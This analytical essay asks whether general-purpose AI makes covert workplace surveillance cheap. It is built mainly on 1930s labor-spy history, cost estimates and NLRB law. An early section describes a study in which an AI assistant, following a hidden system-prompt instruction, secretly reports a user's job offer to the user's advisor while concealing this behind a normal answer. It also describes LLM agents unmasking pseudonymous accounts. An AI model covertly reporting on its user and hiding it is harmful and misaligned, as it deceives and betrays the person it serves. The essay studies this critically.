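# Does General-Purpose AI Make Covert Surveillance by Organizations Cheap?

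## What is covert surveillance by an organization, and what does it cost?

An organization conducts covert surveillance when it collects and uses information about its members or workers and hides from them either that it is doing so or why. Employers have used it mainly to find out who was organizing a union, and sometimes to look into workers' private lives.

Organizations used to need people to carry out covert surveillance. In the mid-1930s Richard Frankensteen led an independent union of American car workers, and his best friend, John Andrews, was an officer of the union's local at Dodge. Andrews was also a labor spy, paid to report secretly on workers' organizing, and every night he wrote a report for a detective agency that Chrysler had hired. The agency paid Andrews $40 a month and charged Chrysler $9 a day, according to *Labor Spies* (Scholl, 1967), a review of a book on the Senate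 hearings into such agencies. Even if the agency billed only for working days, Chrysler was paying about $200 a month for one informer.

In *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) staged a modern counterpart among themselves. A doctoral student asks an AI assistant that the student's advisor set up to look through some files and list what needs doing. The assistant writes the list, but also messages the advisor about a job offer it found in the files. The advisor learns of the offer without paying anyone a daily wage to befriend the student.

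### Where the borders lie

Covert surveillance differs from familiar office monitoring because the organization hides the monitoring or its purpose. If a company tells its staff that it records calls to train newcomers, and uses the recordings only for that, it is monitoring them openly, even if they dislike it. Security logging, the automatic record of who signed in and who opened which file, is also ordinary monitoring when the company uses it to trace break-ins. It becomes covert surveillance when a manager searches the same log for people who have been writing to a union.

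A lawful investigation is harder to distinguish from covert surveillance, because someone looking into missing stock will often keep quiet about it for weeks. But an investigation starts from a suspicion about a particular act, and the suspect normally gets to hear the evidence. Covert surveillance can start without any suspicion and continue indefinitely.

Protective reporting and surveillance can take the same form. Jeong and colleagues compare reports that an assistant might send to someone inside the same company, each a message with evidence attached. In one case, an employee has pasted a secret access key into an AI coding tool. In another, recruiters' replies, résumé edits and requests for references suggest that an employee is job hunting. The researchers class the report about the key as protective and the report about the job hunt as surveillance. They explain the difference with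 contextual integrity, a theory that privacy holds as long as information flows according to the norms of its setting.

Suppose an employee has signed a handbook saying that the company may monitor its devices, and the company gives everyone a writing assistant with a hidden instruction to report any interest in a union. This is covert, even though the employee knows about monitoring in general and a company lawyer would say that the handbook gave notice. The handbook left out the purpose, and nobody could learn from it that a tool for drafting letters also screens for union sympathies. Jeong and colleagues assume that the users they study also know about monitoring in general. Those users can even inspect what the assistant did, although no one realistically has the time to check every file it opened and every message it sent. If the handbook had stated the purpose, this would be disclosed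 monitoring, which can still be illegal.

### The steps

Whoever does the watching, the work breaks down into the same seven jobs.

1. Obtain the data. An informer had to get into the meeting. An employer today often has the mail and the chat logs on its own servers.
2. Read it, or transcribe it if it is speech.
3. Link it to a person. Detectives who joined unions in the 1930s liked to become the secretary, The Spectator (1937) reported, because the secretary had the names of all the members. The online counterpart is deanonymization, finding the real person behind a pseudonymous account or record.
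4. Judge what it means. A recruiter's email may be a sign of a job search or may be junk mail.
5. Report it to someone with power over the person.
6. Act. In the 1930s that meant a warning or the sack.
7. Conceal all of the above, for as long as the surveillance goes on and preferably afterwards.

Andrews did most of these jobs himself, so together they cost his wage plus the agency's markup. When the jobs are done separately, one can become almost free while another stays just as expensive.

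### AI agents and system prompts

General-purpose AI means a model that can do many kinds of task from instructions in ordinary language, without being built for any one of them. The models discussed here are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to take in text and produce text. On its own, such a model only produces text in reply. An AI agent is a general-purpose model connected to tools, such as search, files and email, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The model selects an action based on the request, such as opening a folder. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next action, and this repeats until the task is done.

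The organization deploying a model writes standing instructions for it in a system prompt, which the person using the model usually never sees. Most of these instructions are routine, such as giving the assistant a name, telling it to be brief, or listing subjects to avoid. But the organization can also use the prompt to tell the assistant, in plain English, to forward certain findings to a manager. The assistant then works from both the employer's instructions and the employee's request. Jeong and colleagues point out that this takes no expertise in machine learning. In their threat model, an organization installs an assistant on the devices it manages and gives it broad access to files and messages, but controls only the prompt. The employee cannot change the prompt or disable the assistant, and not using it may look like evasion.

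They also give an exact definition of a surveillant agent. Run the agent once with its ordinary system prompt and once with a surveillance instruction added. The agent is surveillant if two conditions hold in the second run:

- Pr(the agent sends material from the session to someone outside the user's task) ≥ δ, where δ is above zero;
- d(answer with the instruction, answer without it) ≤ ε, where d measures how far apart the two answers are and ε is small.

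The second condition covers the concealment, which here means that the student still gets a good to-do list. Jeong and colleagues deliberately keep the definition broad, so an agent that reports a serious crime would also meet it. The definition describes a mechanism and leaves open whether the report was justified.

### What it costs

A simple formula keeps the different expenses apart:

> total cost = setup + people watched × (cost of obtaining data + cost of reading and linking it) + flagged cases × cost of human checking + probability of exposure × its penalty

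Setup covers what the organization pays for once, such as finding an agency, buying software or writing the prompt. The two costs in the brackets recur for every person watched. The cost of obtaining data ranges from an informer's wage to almost nothing for mail the employer already stores. For a long time, only people could do the reading and linking. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $1 to $4 per profile for an agent that searches the web for the person behind a pseudonymous account, work that could take a human investigator hours.

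Errors add to the cost of surveillance because people have to check the results. Suppose that 50 people in a workforce of 5,000 are organizing, and a program flags 100 employees, 40 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, is only 40%, even though the 60 mistakes amount to about 1% of the uninvolved staff. When true cases are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the people flagged are innocent. Reports from human informers were also unreliable. Agencies doctored them to keep clients worried, and according to The Spectator (1937), one agency told its spy that his reports needed "more meat in them". Clients who wanted the truth had to pay to have the reports checked, and apparently many did not.

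The last term is an expected loss. If an employer estimates a 2% chance that the surveillance will be exposed, and expects exposure to cost $5 million in lawsuits, strikes and bad press, its expected loss is $100,000. The employer spends money on concealment to lower the chance of exposure.

In an invented example, the employer of those 5,000 people pays $20,000 for setup and $1 per employee for data. People do the reading and linking, which takes ten hours per employee at $40 an hour, or $400 per employee. Checking each of the 100 flagged cases costs $500, and the risk of exposure adds the $100,000 just described. The total is about $2.2 million, nearly all of it for reading and linking. If a model does that work for $4 per employee, its cost falls a hundredfold, but the total falls only about elevenfold, to $195,000. More than three-quarters of what remains is for checking and exposure,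 so making the reading free would save only another 10%. If exposure would cost $50 million instead of $5 million, switching from people to the model would cut the total by less than two-thirds.

Surveillance can therefore remain expensive even when one price collapses, and how expensive depends on terms that have little to do with technology. The terms also affect each other. An employer that can read cheaply may decide to watch far more people, which produces more flagged cases and makes the secret more likely to get out. The formula leaves out the cost of acting on what the surveillance finds, such as replacing a dismissed worker. It also counts only the organization's costs, so it includes what the watched people lose only if they can make the organization pay.

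### Was the cost a protection?

The best-known statement of the idea that the expense of surveillance protects privacy comes from a police case, *United States v. Jones* (2012). Officers had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical," because following someone for a month took so many people that the police rarely did it.

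Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) did in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and assumed that following a car unnoticed takes five agents in five cars. They then calculated what the same job would cost by other methods.

| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
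| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper, a radio transmitter hidden in the car, saved only about 60%, since two agents still had to drive behind it around the clock. GPS cut the cost of four weeks of surveillance by a factor of 770 because agents no longer had to follow the car. They spend a total of four hours fitting and removing the device, and the rest of the cost is a $40 service fee. Removing paid human hours is what makes surveillance cheap. Bankston and Soltani also show that the need for those hours had limited how many people the FBI could follow. At the time of the ruling, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following that many people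 with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the Bureau employed.

Their figures cover only the cost of obtaining a location, not the equipment or the work of reviewing the data afterwards. Somebody still had to make sense of four weeks of coordinates from 3,000 cars. In the formula, GPS lowered the first cost in the brackets but not the second, which is the one language models affect. Lermen and colleagues make a similar argument about pseudonymous accounts. They say these accounts had "practical obscurity", meaning that unmasking people was possible in principle but too laborious to do widely. They also say the models mostly pick up the same clues that a skilled investigator would, at a much lower cost.

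Bankston and Soltani propose that police violate a reasonable expectation of privacy when they use a new surveillance technique that costs a tenth or less of the old one. They concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Their proposal draws on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argued that physical and technical obstacles work like rights because they prevent certain conduct without any law, and that lawmakers can replace such an obstacle when technology removes it.

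The obvious objection is that the high cost of surveillance protected people only by accident, and no one was promised that it would last. If an officer may lawfully follow a car down a public road, it is hard to see why doing the same thing cheaply should be wrong. The Supreme Court had already declined, in a 1983 case about a tracking beeper, to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. The protection was also uneven, since it covered only people whom no one thought worth the expense of watching. It did not protect Frankensteen, because Chrysler thought watching him was worth the money, and General Motors paid detective agencies nearly $1 million in two and a half years.

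Bankston and Soltani reply that they are concerned about the balance of power between the state and the individual, not about efficiency itself. They argue that a sudden and very large fall in cost upsets that balance if no new legal limit comes with it. This seems right as far as it goes. Legislators rarely forbid what nobody can afford to do, so the law may have few limits on surveillance that used to be too expensive. That is a reason to review the law, even if no one ever had a right to surveillance being expensive. The tenfold rule is weaker as a test for judges, because it depends on wages and phone company fees.

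The argument applies only partly to employers. The Fourth Amendment, under which *Jones* was decided, restrains the government, not private companies, and a company that already holds its workers' messages never faced the cost of a five-car tail. Surden's remedy of replacing a lost practical cost with a legal one still applies. For an employer, that legal cost is the last term of the formula, the probability of exposure times the penalty, and a legislature can raise it however cheap reading the messages becomes.

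## How did employers spy on union organizing before computers?

In the mid-1930s, American employers could pay a detective agency for the names of workers who were joining a union. More than 200 agencies sold what they called "industrial service", according to The Spectator. Pinkerton was the most famous. Its biggest competitors included the William J. Burns agency, the Railway Audit and Inspection Company, and Corporations Auxiliary, which paid John Andrews to report on his friend at Dodge.

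Pinkerton started out catching railroad conductors who stole from their employers. In *Private Detective Agencies and Labour Discipline in the United States, 1855–1946*, Weiss (1986) describes one of them, Oscar Caldwell, who went on trial in 1855. Other railroad workers helped pay Caldwell's lawyers, and Weiss wonders whether they saw what he took as part of his wages. By 1873 Pinkerton had an operative in the Pennsylvania coalfields, and twenty years later committees of both houses of Congress reported on the agency's part in labor disputes. Employers kept using spies after those reports. In the 1910s, General Atterbury of the Pennsylvania Railroad told a federal commission, "We have a spy system," and added that there would always be one until somebody found a better way of handling labor relations.

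Corporations Auxiliary only spied on workers for employers, whereas Burns also took divorce cases and guarded offices. Dunn (1930), a labor researcher whose papers a congressional committee printed in *Investigation of Communist Propaganda*, had followed Corporations Auxiliary for years. The company claimed never to have fewer than 1,000 operatives on its lists. In New York, it used the name International Auxiliary with clients and Eastern Engineering when hiring spies, both at the same address.

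Some employers hired informers directly instead of going through an agency. San Francisco's Industrial Association employed one, apparently from 1934, and the Labor Archives and Research Center holds his reports as *Reports of Undercover Informant "Tommy"* (1937). Tommy went around the city every day, starting at the waterfront, and wrote down what the unions and the Communist Party were doing.

### How agencies recruited informers

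Agencies employed professional detectives. Some only followed people and needed no disguise. Others worked under a "cover", either taking a job in the plant or posing as salesmen in the streets around it. Those who worked outside the plant were known in the trade as "missionaries", and they paid particular attention to workers' wives, according to *Labor Espionage*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (1938) summary of a Senate inquiry into the business.

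A newcomer had to win people's trust before he heard anything useful, so agencies also recruited workers who already had it. They called this "hooking". A hooked man sold information without knowing that it went to a detective agency and then to his own employer. C. M. Kuhl, an operative with fourteen years' experience, described his method to the Senate. He looked for a married man who was short of money, ideally one whose wife wanted more or who had no car. He then offered the man extra pay for news from the plant, claiming to represent bankers, bondholders or an insurance company that wanted to know what went on there.

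Getting out was harder, because by the time a hooked man understood whom he was working for, the agency had his receipts and his first reports in his own handwriting. Kuhl said that good men were hard to hook, so the agency tried to keep them. According to The Spectator, a former officer of the National Corporation Service, another large agency, testified that over 200 of the roughly 300 operatives he had kept records on were hooked men.

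One of Corporations Auxiliary's hooked men was Roy Williams, who had worked at the Graham-Paige car company for 17 years. Frankensteen, the union leader whom Andrews betrayed, called Williams probably the best-liked man in the plant. His fellow workers elected him recording secretary of their local and later a trustee. For the last three of his 17 years there, he also reported to the agency. When he discovered what he had got into and tried to stop, an agency man told him his work was perfectly all right and persuaded him to stay. He eventually signed a confession in front of Frankensteen and lost his job.

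Agencies also recruited spies through help-wanted ads. Dunn describes ads for weavers or boilermakers that named no employer. An applicant got a letter from "Eastern Engineering" inviting him to an interview and asking him to bring both his own letter and the company's reply, which presumably left him with nothing on paper. At the interview he learned that the permanent position with good pay was a job as a labor spy.

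Union officers could earn more as spies. An agency offered Carl Holderman, a district manager of the hosiery workers' union, $150 a month, nearly four times what Andrews got. He was to mail in reports and press for higher wages and shorter hours at two mills of the Gotham Hosiery Company. At the same time, the agency was warning Gotham's management of coming trouble at those mills and offering to deal with it. Instead of following the agency's instructions, Holderman told his union about the offer.

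### What happened to the reports

An informer inside a plant normally wrote a daily report on what he had seen and heard, mainly about the union. He might sign it with a number instead of a name. The agency's office staff rewrote the report before sending it to the client. One detective testified that when clients felt they were getting too little information, he told the spies under him to use their imagination. One agency, Corporations Auxiliary, also sent clients a weekly confidential bulletin on labor conditions. Dunn noticed that most of its "inside stuff" came from union journals and the daily papers.

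The client wanted names above all. Managers warned the people on the list to stay away from the union, or fired them immediately. Some employers shared a blacklist of people not to hire, so a fired worker might be unable to get a job with them either.

Many informers also tried to influence their coworkers. At a Pennsylvania foundry where most of the molders were union men, workers resisted a new production system. The agency placed several operatives among the molders, who persuaded them to accept it, and later told other clients that the union there was "being gradually forgotten". In another sales letter, the same agency described a fully unionized plant of 425 employees that hired two of its operatives. Eight months later the plant had no union agreement, and there had been no strike. The agency was advertising itself and had every reason to take credit for whatever happened, but its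 letters do show what employers were willing to pay for.

Companies that hired spies for their own plants tended to find other uses for them. Chrysler's head of purchasing testified that he had detectives report on suppliers, often before buying anything from them and without telling the suppliers' managers. General Motors asked Pinkerton to spy on Chrysler's spies. During a 1935 strike at General Motors' Chevrolet plant in Toledo, Pinkerton men working for the company followed the Assistant Secretary of Labor, who had come to mediate, and two of them took the hotel room next to his to listen to his negotiations.

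### How the Senate counted the spies

Most of this testimony comes from a Senate subcommittee that Robert La Follette Jr. of Wisconsin chaired from 1936. The subcommittee published its findings on spying in *Industrial espionage* (La Follette, 1937).

The committee began by sending questionnaires to more than 800 agencies that it believed were doing industrial work. About 250 never replied, and 500 did not acknowledge any spying. The committee had independent evidence that at least 50 of those 500 were running labor spies at the time, and it lacked the staff to check most of the others. In all, it identified 155 agencies as active, either from their own admissions or from other evidence. It called the answers it received mostly untrustworthy, "if not completely fraudulent".

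The committee then turned to the agencies' own files, and the agencies tried to destroy them. One sent a bundle of spy reports out the back door while a committee staff member was coming in the front with a subpoena. Others used ink eradicator on their ledgers or kept moving records from office to office. The staff collected waste paper from agency offices in several cities and pieced it together, recovering ledger pages, card files of operatives, and reports.

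From the surviving records, the committee listed 3,871 spies for the years 1933 to 1936 and about 2,500 companies that had bought their services. The number of spies is a minimum, because it comes from the incomplete records of only some of the agencies and leaves out spies whom companies or employers' associations employed directly. But many people on the list may have worked for only part of those four years, so the number of listed spies at work on any given day was probably lower.

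The committee found 304 union members among the detectives in one agency's records. Later histories identify the agency as Pinkerton. A hundred of these detectives held union office, including a national vice president, 14 presidents of locals and 38 secretaries. An earlier schedule that Pinkerton itself had handed over listed only 132 union members, 47 of them officers. Its totals may be lower because it covered a shorter period. In both sources, about a third of the detectives who had joined a union held office. Historians have sometimes mistakenly applied that share to all Pinkerton employees.

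### What a spy cost

General Motors officials testified that their plants paid detective agencies $994,855.68 between January 1934 and July 1936, including $419,850.10 to Pinkerton. The total averaged about $32,100 a month over the 31 months. The table converts this and the known prices of single informers into 2026 dollars, using consumer prices roughly 24 times those of 1935.

| Payment | Mid-1930s | 2026 dollars, roughly |
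|---|---|---|
| General Motors to all agencies, 31 months | $994,856 | $24 million |
| General Motors to all agencies, per month | $32,100 | $770,000 |
| General Motors to Pinkerton, per month | $13,500 | $325,000 |
| Chrysler to Corporations Auxiliary for Andrews, per day | $9 | $215 |
| The same for a year of 260 working days | $2,340 | $56,000 |
| Corporations Auxiliary to Andrews, per month | $40 | $960 |
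| Agency's offer to Holderman, per month | $150 | $3,600 |

The price Scholl gives for Andrews is from a single case, but it is consistent with other evidence. Dunn wrote in 1926 that Corporations Auxiliary's charges started at $150 a month, slightly less than Chrysler paid for Andrews, and rose with the number of spies.

Roughly four-fifths of Chrysler's money went to the agency rather than to Andrews. The agency had to pay recruiters, supervisors, salesmen and the people who rewrote the reports, and it also took a profit. Andrews was cheap because he already had a job. Car workers earned an average of $26.99 for each week they worked, TIME reported in late 1935, so $40 a month added about a third to an ordinary wage. Chrysler was also paying him to build cars, so it did not have to pay separately for his access to the plant, the union and Frankensteen's family.

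Obtaining the data was the main expense in the cost formula, and nearly all of it was labor. The client paid little for setup because the agency already existed. Reading and linking cost little extra because the informer knew everybody by name or, as secretary, held the membership list. Checking a report properly would have meant paying for another spy. A Burns detective told the committee that he had known Burns men to check on other Burns men, and that someone might have been checking on him.

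Employers also paid to reduce the risk of exposure, mainly through what the agencies spent on false names, subsidiaries and secret offices. Until federal labor law began to have a real effect in the later 1930s, an employer who was found out risked little beyond bad publicity and angry workers. Informers such as Williams, who was out of work with two children to support, had more to lose.

The surveillance was cheap relative to the number of people watched. According to Romer's *Profile of General Motors* (1937), the company's 69 American plants employed 55% of the country's 320,000 car workers, or 176,000 people. General Motors was therefore spending about $2.20 a year on detectives per worker, a little over $50 in 2026 money. The company gave its average yearly wage as $1,525, while independent reports that Romer preferred put a car worker's pay at just under $900. On either figure, detectives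 cost at most about a quarter of one percent of the wage bill.

But $2.20 bought very thin coverage. General Motors' whole budget would have paid for about 165 informers at Andrews's price, or two or three per plant and one for every 1,070 workers. They could sit in on union meetings and identify the leaders, but they could not listen to everyone. One informer for every 20 workers would have taken 8,800 people, more than twice as many as the committee listed for the entire country, and would have cost about $20 million a year. General Motors made $167 million in 1935, so it could have afforded this, though its shareholders would probably have objected. Recruiting that many spies secretly seems close to impossible.

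Informers cost small employers more relative to their payroll. At Andrews's price, one informer would have added 5% to the payroll of a workshop with 50 people earning $900 each. The expense of spying protected people in small workplaces and ordinary members of big unions who never said much at meetings, but it did little to protect organizers in large plants.

### The $80 million estimate

The best-known figure for the trade as a whole is much larger than any of these. The Spectator reported the committee's estimate that American employers together spent $80 million a year or more, about $1.9 billion today, but did not show how the sum was calculated. It may have been based on the number of union locals in the country instead of the number of known spies, though this is a guess. The Burns detective said that in more than twenty years he had found informers in every union organization. Taking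 him at his word and multiplying the number of locals by the price of one informer would give a very large sum.

The $80 million figure fits badly with the committee's own count of spies. Divided among 3,871 spies, it comes to more than $20,600 each, nearly nine times the $2,340 Chrysler paid for Andrews in a year. The committee's list is incomplete, so the real average would be lower. But to bring it down to $2,340, about 34,000 spies would have had to work all year, and the committee found fewer than 4,000 over four years.

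Company accounts also raise doubts about the $80 million estimate. General Motors, an enthusiastic customer and one of the country's three largest manufacturers by assets, spent about $385,000 a year. More than 200 companies would have had to spend that much to reach $80 million. At General Motors' rate of spending per worker, $80 million would have covered over 36 million workers, more than all the nonfarm employees in the United States at the time.

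Pinkerton's income supports the same conclusion. A September 1936 press caption on Wikimedia Commons for the photograph *"Pinkertons" tell all* gives the agency's gross income for the first seven months of that year as nearly $1.5 million. At that rate, Pinkerton would have earned about $2.6 million a year from all its work, or roughly one-thirtieth of $80 million.

The estimate could still be right, because many companies ran their own spies, whose wages never appeared in an agency's books. Romer thought General Motors' own network was almost as developed as Ford's feared service. The estimate may also have included spending on guards and strikebreakers. But the surviving evidence supports a much smaller figure. If all 3,871 listed spies had worked a full year at Andrews's price, they would have cost employers about $9 million. If each of the 2,500 known clients had paid the $150 monthly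 minimum all year, the total would have been $4.5 million. Both figures leave out the agencies whose records the committee never saw, so the true total may well have been several times higher.

General Motors' figure of $994,855.68 is the most reliable, because company officials gave it under oath, to the cent, and had no reason to exaggerate it. It may include some ordinary detective work, such as catching thieves, but the committee found that such work made up little of the agencies' industrial business. The count of 3,871 spies is reliable as a minimum, but the $80 million figure is best left out of any calculation.

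### Why poor reports still damaged unions

The committee thought that doctored reports harmed employers too, by keeping them afraid of unrest that the agencies had exaggerated or stirred up. Doctoring the reports does not seem to have made the spying less effective against unions.

The most extreme case is a local of typewriter workers in Hartford, Connecticut, which had 2,500 paid members when an operative of International Auxiliary arrived in the city in 1934. He became the local's secretary. In less than a year, paid membership fell to 75, and only eight or ten people regularly came to meetings. In November 1935 the American Federation of Labor sent all its locals a questionnaire about espionage. The spy filled in the Hartford local's copy and answered "no knowledge" to more than half the questions. A week after his reply arrived, the union paper exposed him and published his photograph.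 He may have had help, since NYU Libraries hold a file on the exposure of Corporations Auxiliary "spies", in the plural, in Hartford in 1935 and 1936.

In Flint, Michigan, where General Motors had several plants, union membership fell from 26,000 to 122 between 1935 and 1936. Paid informers among the union's officials probably don't explain the whole fall, though The Spectator blames them for all of it, as it does in Hartford. Unions also lose members through layoffs, failed strikes and quarrels, and nobody compared Flint with a similar town that had no spies. But an organizer who went to Flint told the Senate that he could not get more than 25 or 30 people to a meeting. When he visited workers at home to ask why, they told him they were afraid. They knew there were spies in the local, and they had watched it collapse.

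Informers can cause this kind of fear even when their reports are inaccurate. Suppose a worker earning $900 a year thinks there is a one in ten chance that someone at the meeting will give his name to the company, and that he would then be out of work for six months. He would lose $450, so going to the meeting has an expected cost of $45, or about two and a half weeks' pay. It makes no difference to him whether the informer misspells his name or invents half of what he said, and it hardly matters whether there is an informer at all, as long as he thinks there may be one.

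Mistakes hurt workers far more than employers, and could even add to the effect. When an agency named the wrong man and the company fired him, he lost his living, but the company could usually replace him in years when many people were looking for jobs. Everyone else in the shop learned that a rumor was enough to get a person fired, and that staying out of the union might not protect them if their friends were in it.

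A spy who held union office could also do harm even if he reported nothing accurate. As secretary of a local, he could lose letters, let dues lapse, or start arguments that drove people away. When members found out that a man like Williams had been working for the company, they had reason to wonder whether the next popular candidate was a spy too.

Even so, spying could not suppress a union indefinitely. In Flint, the organizer stopped holding public meetings and met small groups in members' basements after work, sometimes with the lights off so that nobody could see who else was there. One weekend he held 19 of these meetings. When the groups were strong enough, he brought them together and they went public. By January 1937, six months after the period in which General Motors spent its million dollars on detectives, sit-down strikes in five of its plants had almost stopped production, and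 the company was negotiating with the union's national officers.

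## Did public exposure and labor law end the labor spy?

Pinkerton's board voted in April 1937 to stop supplying labor spies. The agency's head, Robert Pinkerton, had defended the business before the La Follette committee, saying that a man running a company had to keep informed about how it was being run. He also gave the senators a file of more than 2,000 convictions for assaults, bombings and murders connected with labor, but would not reveal its sources because he thought doing so would endanger his operatives. The agency still sells security services, although La Follette had charged that it would collapse without its labor spies.

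### What exposure did

The committee identified spies through subpoenas and through ledgers its staff pieced together from waste paper. Publishing a spy's name usually ended his usefulness in that plant because his workmates stopped trusting him, as happened to the secretary of the Hartford local. Publicity also hurt the agencies' clients, whose managers had to explain their spending under oath. The Spectator reported that the country was most astounded to learn that the agencies' targets included government officers, such as the federal mediator in Toledo. The inquiry cost $200,000 over four years, according to Time's *The Congress Smothered in Aliens*, or about a fifth of what General Motors alone paid detectives in 31 months.

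Exposure probably worked best on agencies with a reputation to lose. Pinkerton also supplied guards, and those customers might not want to hire from a firm famous for betraying workers. Corporations Auxiliary sold only spying and already traded under several names, so it had less to lose and could more easily have started again under a new name.

Pinkerton's vote is good evidence that it wanted to leave the business, but how much the committee influenced that decision is hard to tell. In February 1937, after the sit-down strikes, General Motors recognized the car workers' union. In April the Senate voted 75 to 3 for a resolution that condemned both sit-down strikes and employers who used industrial spies and other anti-union methods. Time noted that the part about employers was three times as long. The same month, the Supreme Court upheld the federal law that protected organizing. Any of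 these events could have persuaded Pinkerton that its best customers were about to leave.

Union growth alone would have cut demand for spies. American unions at least doubled their membership between 1935 and 1940. Once a company bargains with a union and deducts dues from wages, its payroll office has a list of members, so it doesn't need to pay an informer for one. Nobody seems to have repeated the committee's count of spies in later years, so the size and causes of the decline are unknown.

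### The Wagner Act

Employers had a legal reason to stop spying almost two years before Pinkerton stopped. The National Labor Relations Act, usually called the Wagner Act, became law in July 1935. Section 7 gives most private-sector employees the right to organize and to act together over pay and conditions. Section 8 forbids employers to interfere with that right or to punish people for using it. The act also created the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to hear complaints.

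Many employers kept using labor spies after the act passed. General Motors was still paying Pinkerton a year later, and Pinkerton's 1936 income shows no sign that the trade was shrinking. Company lawyers widely expected the Supreme Court to strike the act down. The board had so much trouble enforcing it that it asked Congress for help, and the Senate responded by ordering the La Follette inquiry. Because the inquiry began partly as a way to make the law work, the effects of the law and the publicity are hard to separate, even in principle. We can say with some confidence that the ban did little while employers expected to escape it.

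The act does not mention spying. The board and the courts developed the rules against it from the act's general ban on interference. *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (Abruzzo, 2022) sets out these rules. Abruzzo was then the board's general counsel, the official who decides which cases to prosecute. An employer breaks the law if it does something out of the ordinary to observe union activity, and a federal appeals court held in 1941 that this applies to both open and secret observation. An employer also may not introduce monitoring in response to organizing or use equipment it already has to find out who is organizing. One food company lost a case because managers went through break-room camera footage to see who was handing out union literature.

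The board also forbids employers to create the impression of surveillance. It asks whether reasonable employees would assume from what a manager said that someone was watching their union activities. A manager who says the cameras record union talk can break this rule even if they record no sound. The rule addresses the problem in Flint, where fear of informers emptied the union's meetings.

The two rules are not equally easy to enforce, because the board cannot open a case until someone files a charge, normally within six months of learning of the violation. Workers know when a supervisor has hinted that he is watching them, but they may never learn that someone searched their messages. An employer that boasts about its surveillance is therefore easier to catch than one that keeps quiet, although both have broken the law.

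Courts and the board still apply the rules. In *NCRNC, LLC v. NLRB* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that an employer had unlawfully watched union activity, though on narrower grounds than the board's. In July 2026 the NLRB (2026) ruled against Amazon over its warehouse operations in Staten Island, New York. One security guard had watched an employee's union activities and confiscated union literature, and another had given workers the impression that they were under surveillance. Both guards worked for a contractor, but the board treated them as Amazon's agents, so Amazon was liable for their conduct.

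### What a violation costs

The board can order an employer to stop and to post a notice in the workplace promising to obey the law. If the employer fired someone, the board can also order it to offer the job back and pay the lost wages, minus what the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime. It cannot impose fines. The Supreme Court ruled in 1938 that the board can remedy harm but not punish.

Suppose a company reads its employees' messages, identifies an organizer who earns $50,000 a year, and fires her. She is out of work for six months and then finds a job at $40,000. Two years after the firing, the labor board rules in her favor. The company owes her $25,000 in lost pay for the first six months and $15,000 for the next eighteen, a total of $40,000 plus interest. If it had read everyone's messages and fired nobody, it would owe no money and would only have to post a notice.

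The hypothetical employer in the cost example expected exposure to cost $5 million. Back pay of $40,000 for one organizer is less than 1% of that, so nearly all of the deterrent has to come from strikes, private lawsuits and bad press. A company may consider $40,000 a reasonable price if it thinks firing one organizer will stop a union drive.

Delay reduces the deterrent further. A Starbucks case that included an impression-of-surveillance finding had a one-day hearing in April 2023 and was still before the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, in September 2026. In another case, a judge dismissed a surveillance charge in January 2023, and the NLRB (2026) took until April 2026 to uphold the dismissal. One of the three members who decided it thought the employer had at least created an impression of surveillance, so the test leaves room for disagreement. By the time such cases are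 decided, many of the workers in the organizing campaign have probably moved on.

The board has tried to strengthen the remedies for violations. In *Thryv* (2022), it extended compensation beyond back pay to other financial losses that a firing causes. In *Cemex* (2023), it held that an employer whose violations would invalidate a union election can be ordered to bargain with the union without another vote. An employer that spied on workers to keep a union out might fear such an order far more than back pay. But the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the board to reconsider both decisions. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, Carey (2026) points out that courts have repeatedly rejected the *Thryv* remedies and argues that *Cemex* conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, although one appeals court enforced it this year.

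### The bill that would have banned labor spying

La Follette and his colleague Elbert Thomas of Utah wrote a bill that would have banned the practices they had uncovered: spying on labor, professional strikebreaking, armed company guards off company property, and private stocks of weapons such as machine guns and gas bombs. With an explicit ban, nobody would have had to argue that spying was a form of interference.

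The administration supported the bill. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of the Attorney General* (1939), Frank Murphy called it an "enlightened measure" and placed it among the laws that defend civil rights. He had two minor reservations. He did not want the FBI to open its conviction records to employers hiring guards, and he thought his own department, not the Secretary of Labor, should bring the lawsuits. But Murphy named labor espionage only once, in a list. He was mostly concerned with armed guards and munitions, and apparently saw gas bombs as a more urgent problem than spying. His example was the violence during a steel strike in Monroe, Michigan.

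The Senate took up the bill in the spring of 1940, while Germany was overrunning western Europe. Time reported that Congress was paying attention only to defense, and La Follette gave up parts of the bill to save the rest. Senator Robert Reynolds of North Carolina, who had devoted most of his career to keeping foreigners out of the country, added an amendment that limited aliens to 10% of the workforce in any interstate business. He then added another that made it a crime to employ a Communist or a member of a Nazi bund, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and five years in prison. Some senators objected that no employer could ever be sure he was obeying the law, but the amendment passed without a recorded vote.

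The penalty for hiring Communists was odd in a bill against labor spies, because an employer who faced prison for hiring one would have had a strong reason to investigate his workers' politics. The Senate passed what was left of the bill, but it died in the House. Bad timing and the amendments explain most of the bill's failure. The inquiry's success may also have hurt it. By 1940 the best-known agency had already stopped labor spying and the Wagner Act was in force, so legislators could easily have thought the problem was over.

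### Consultants and the 1959 reporting law

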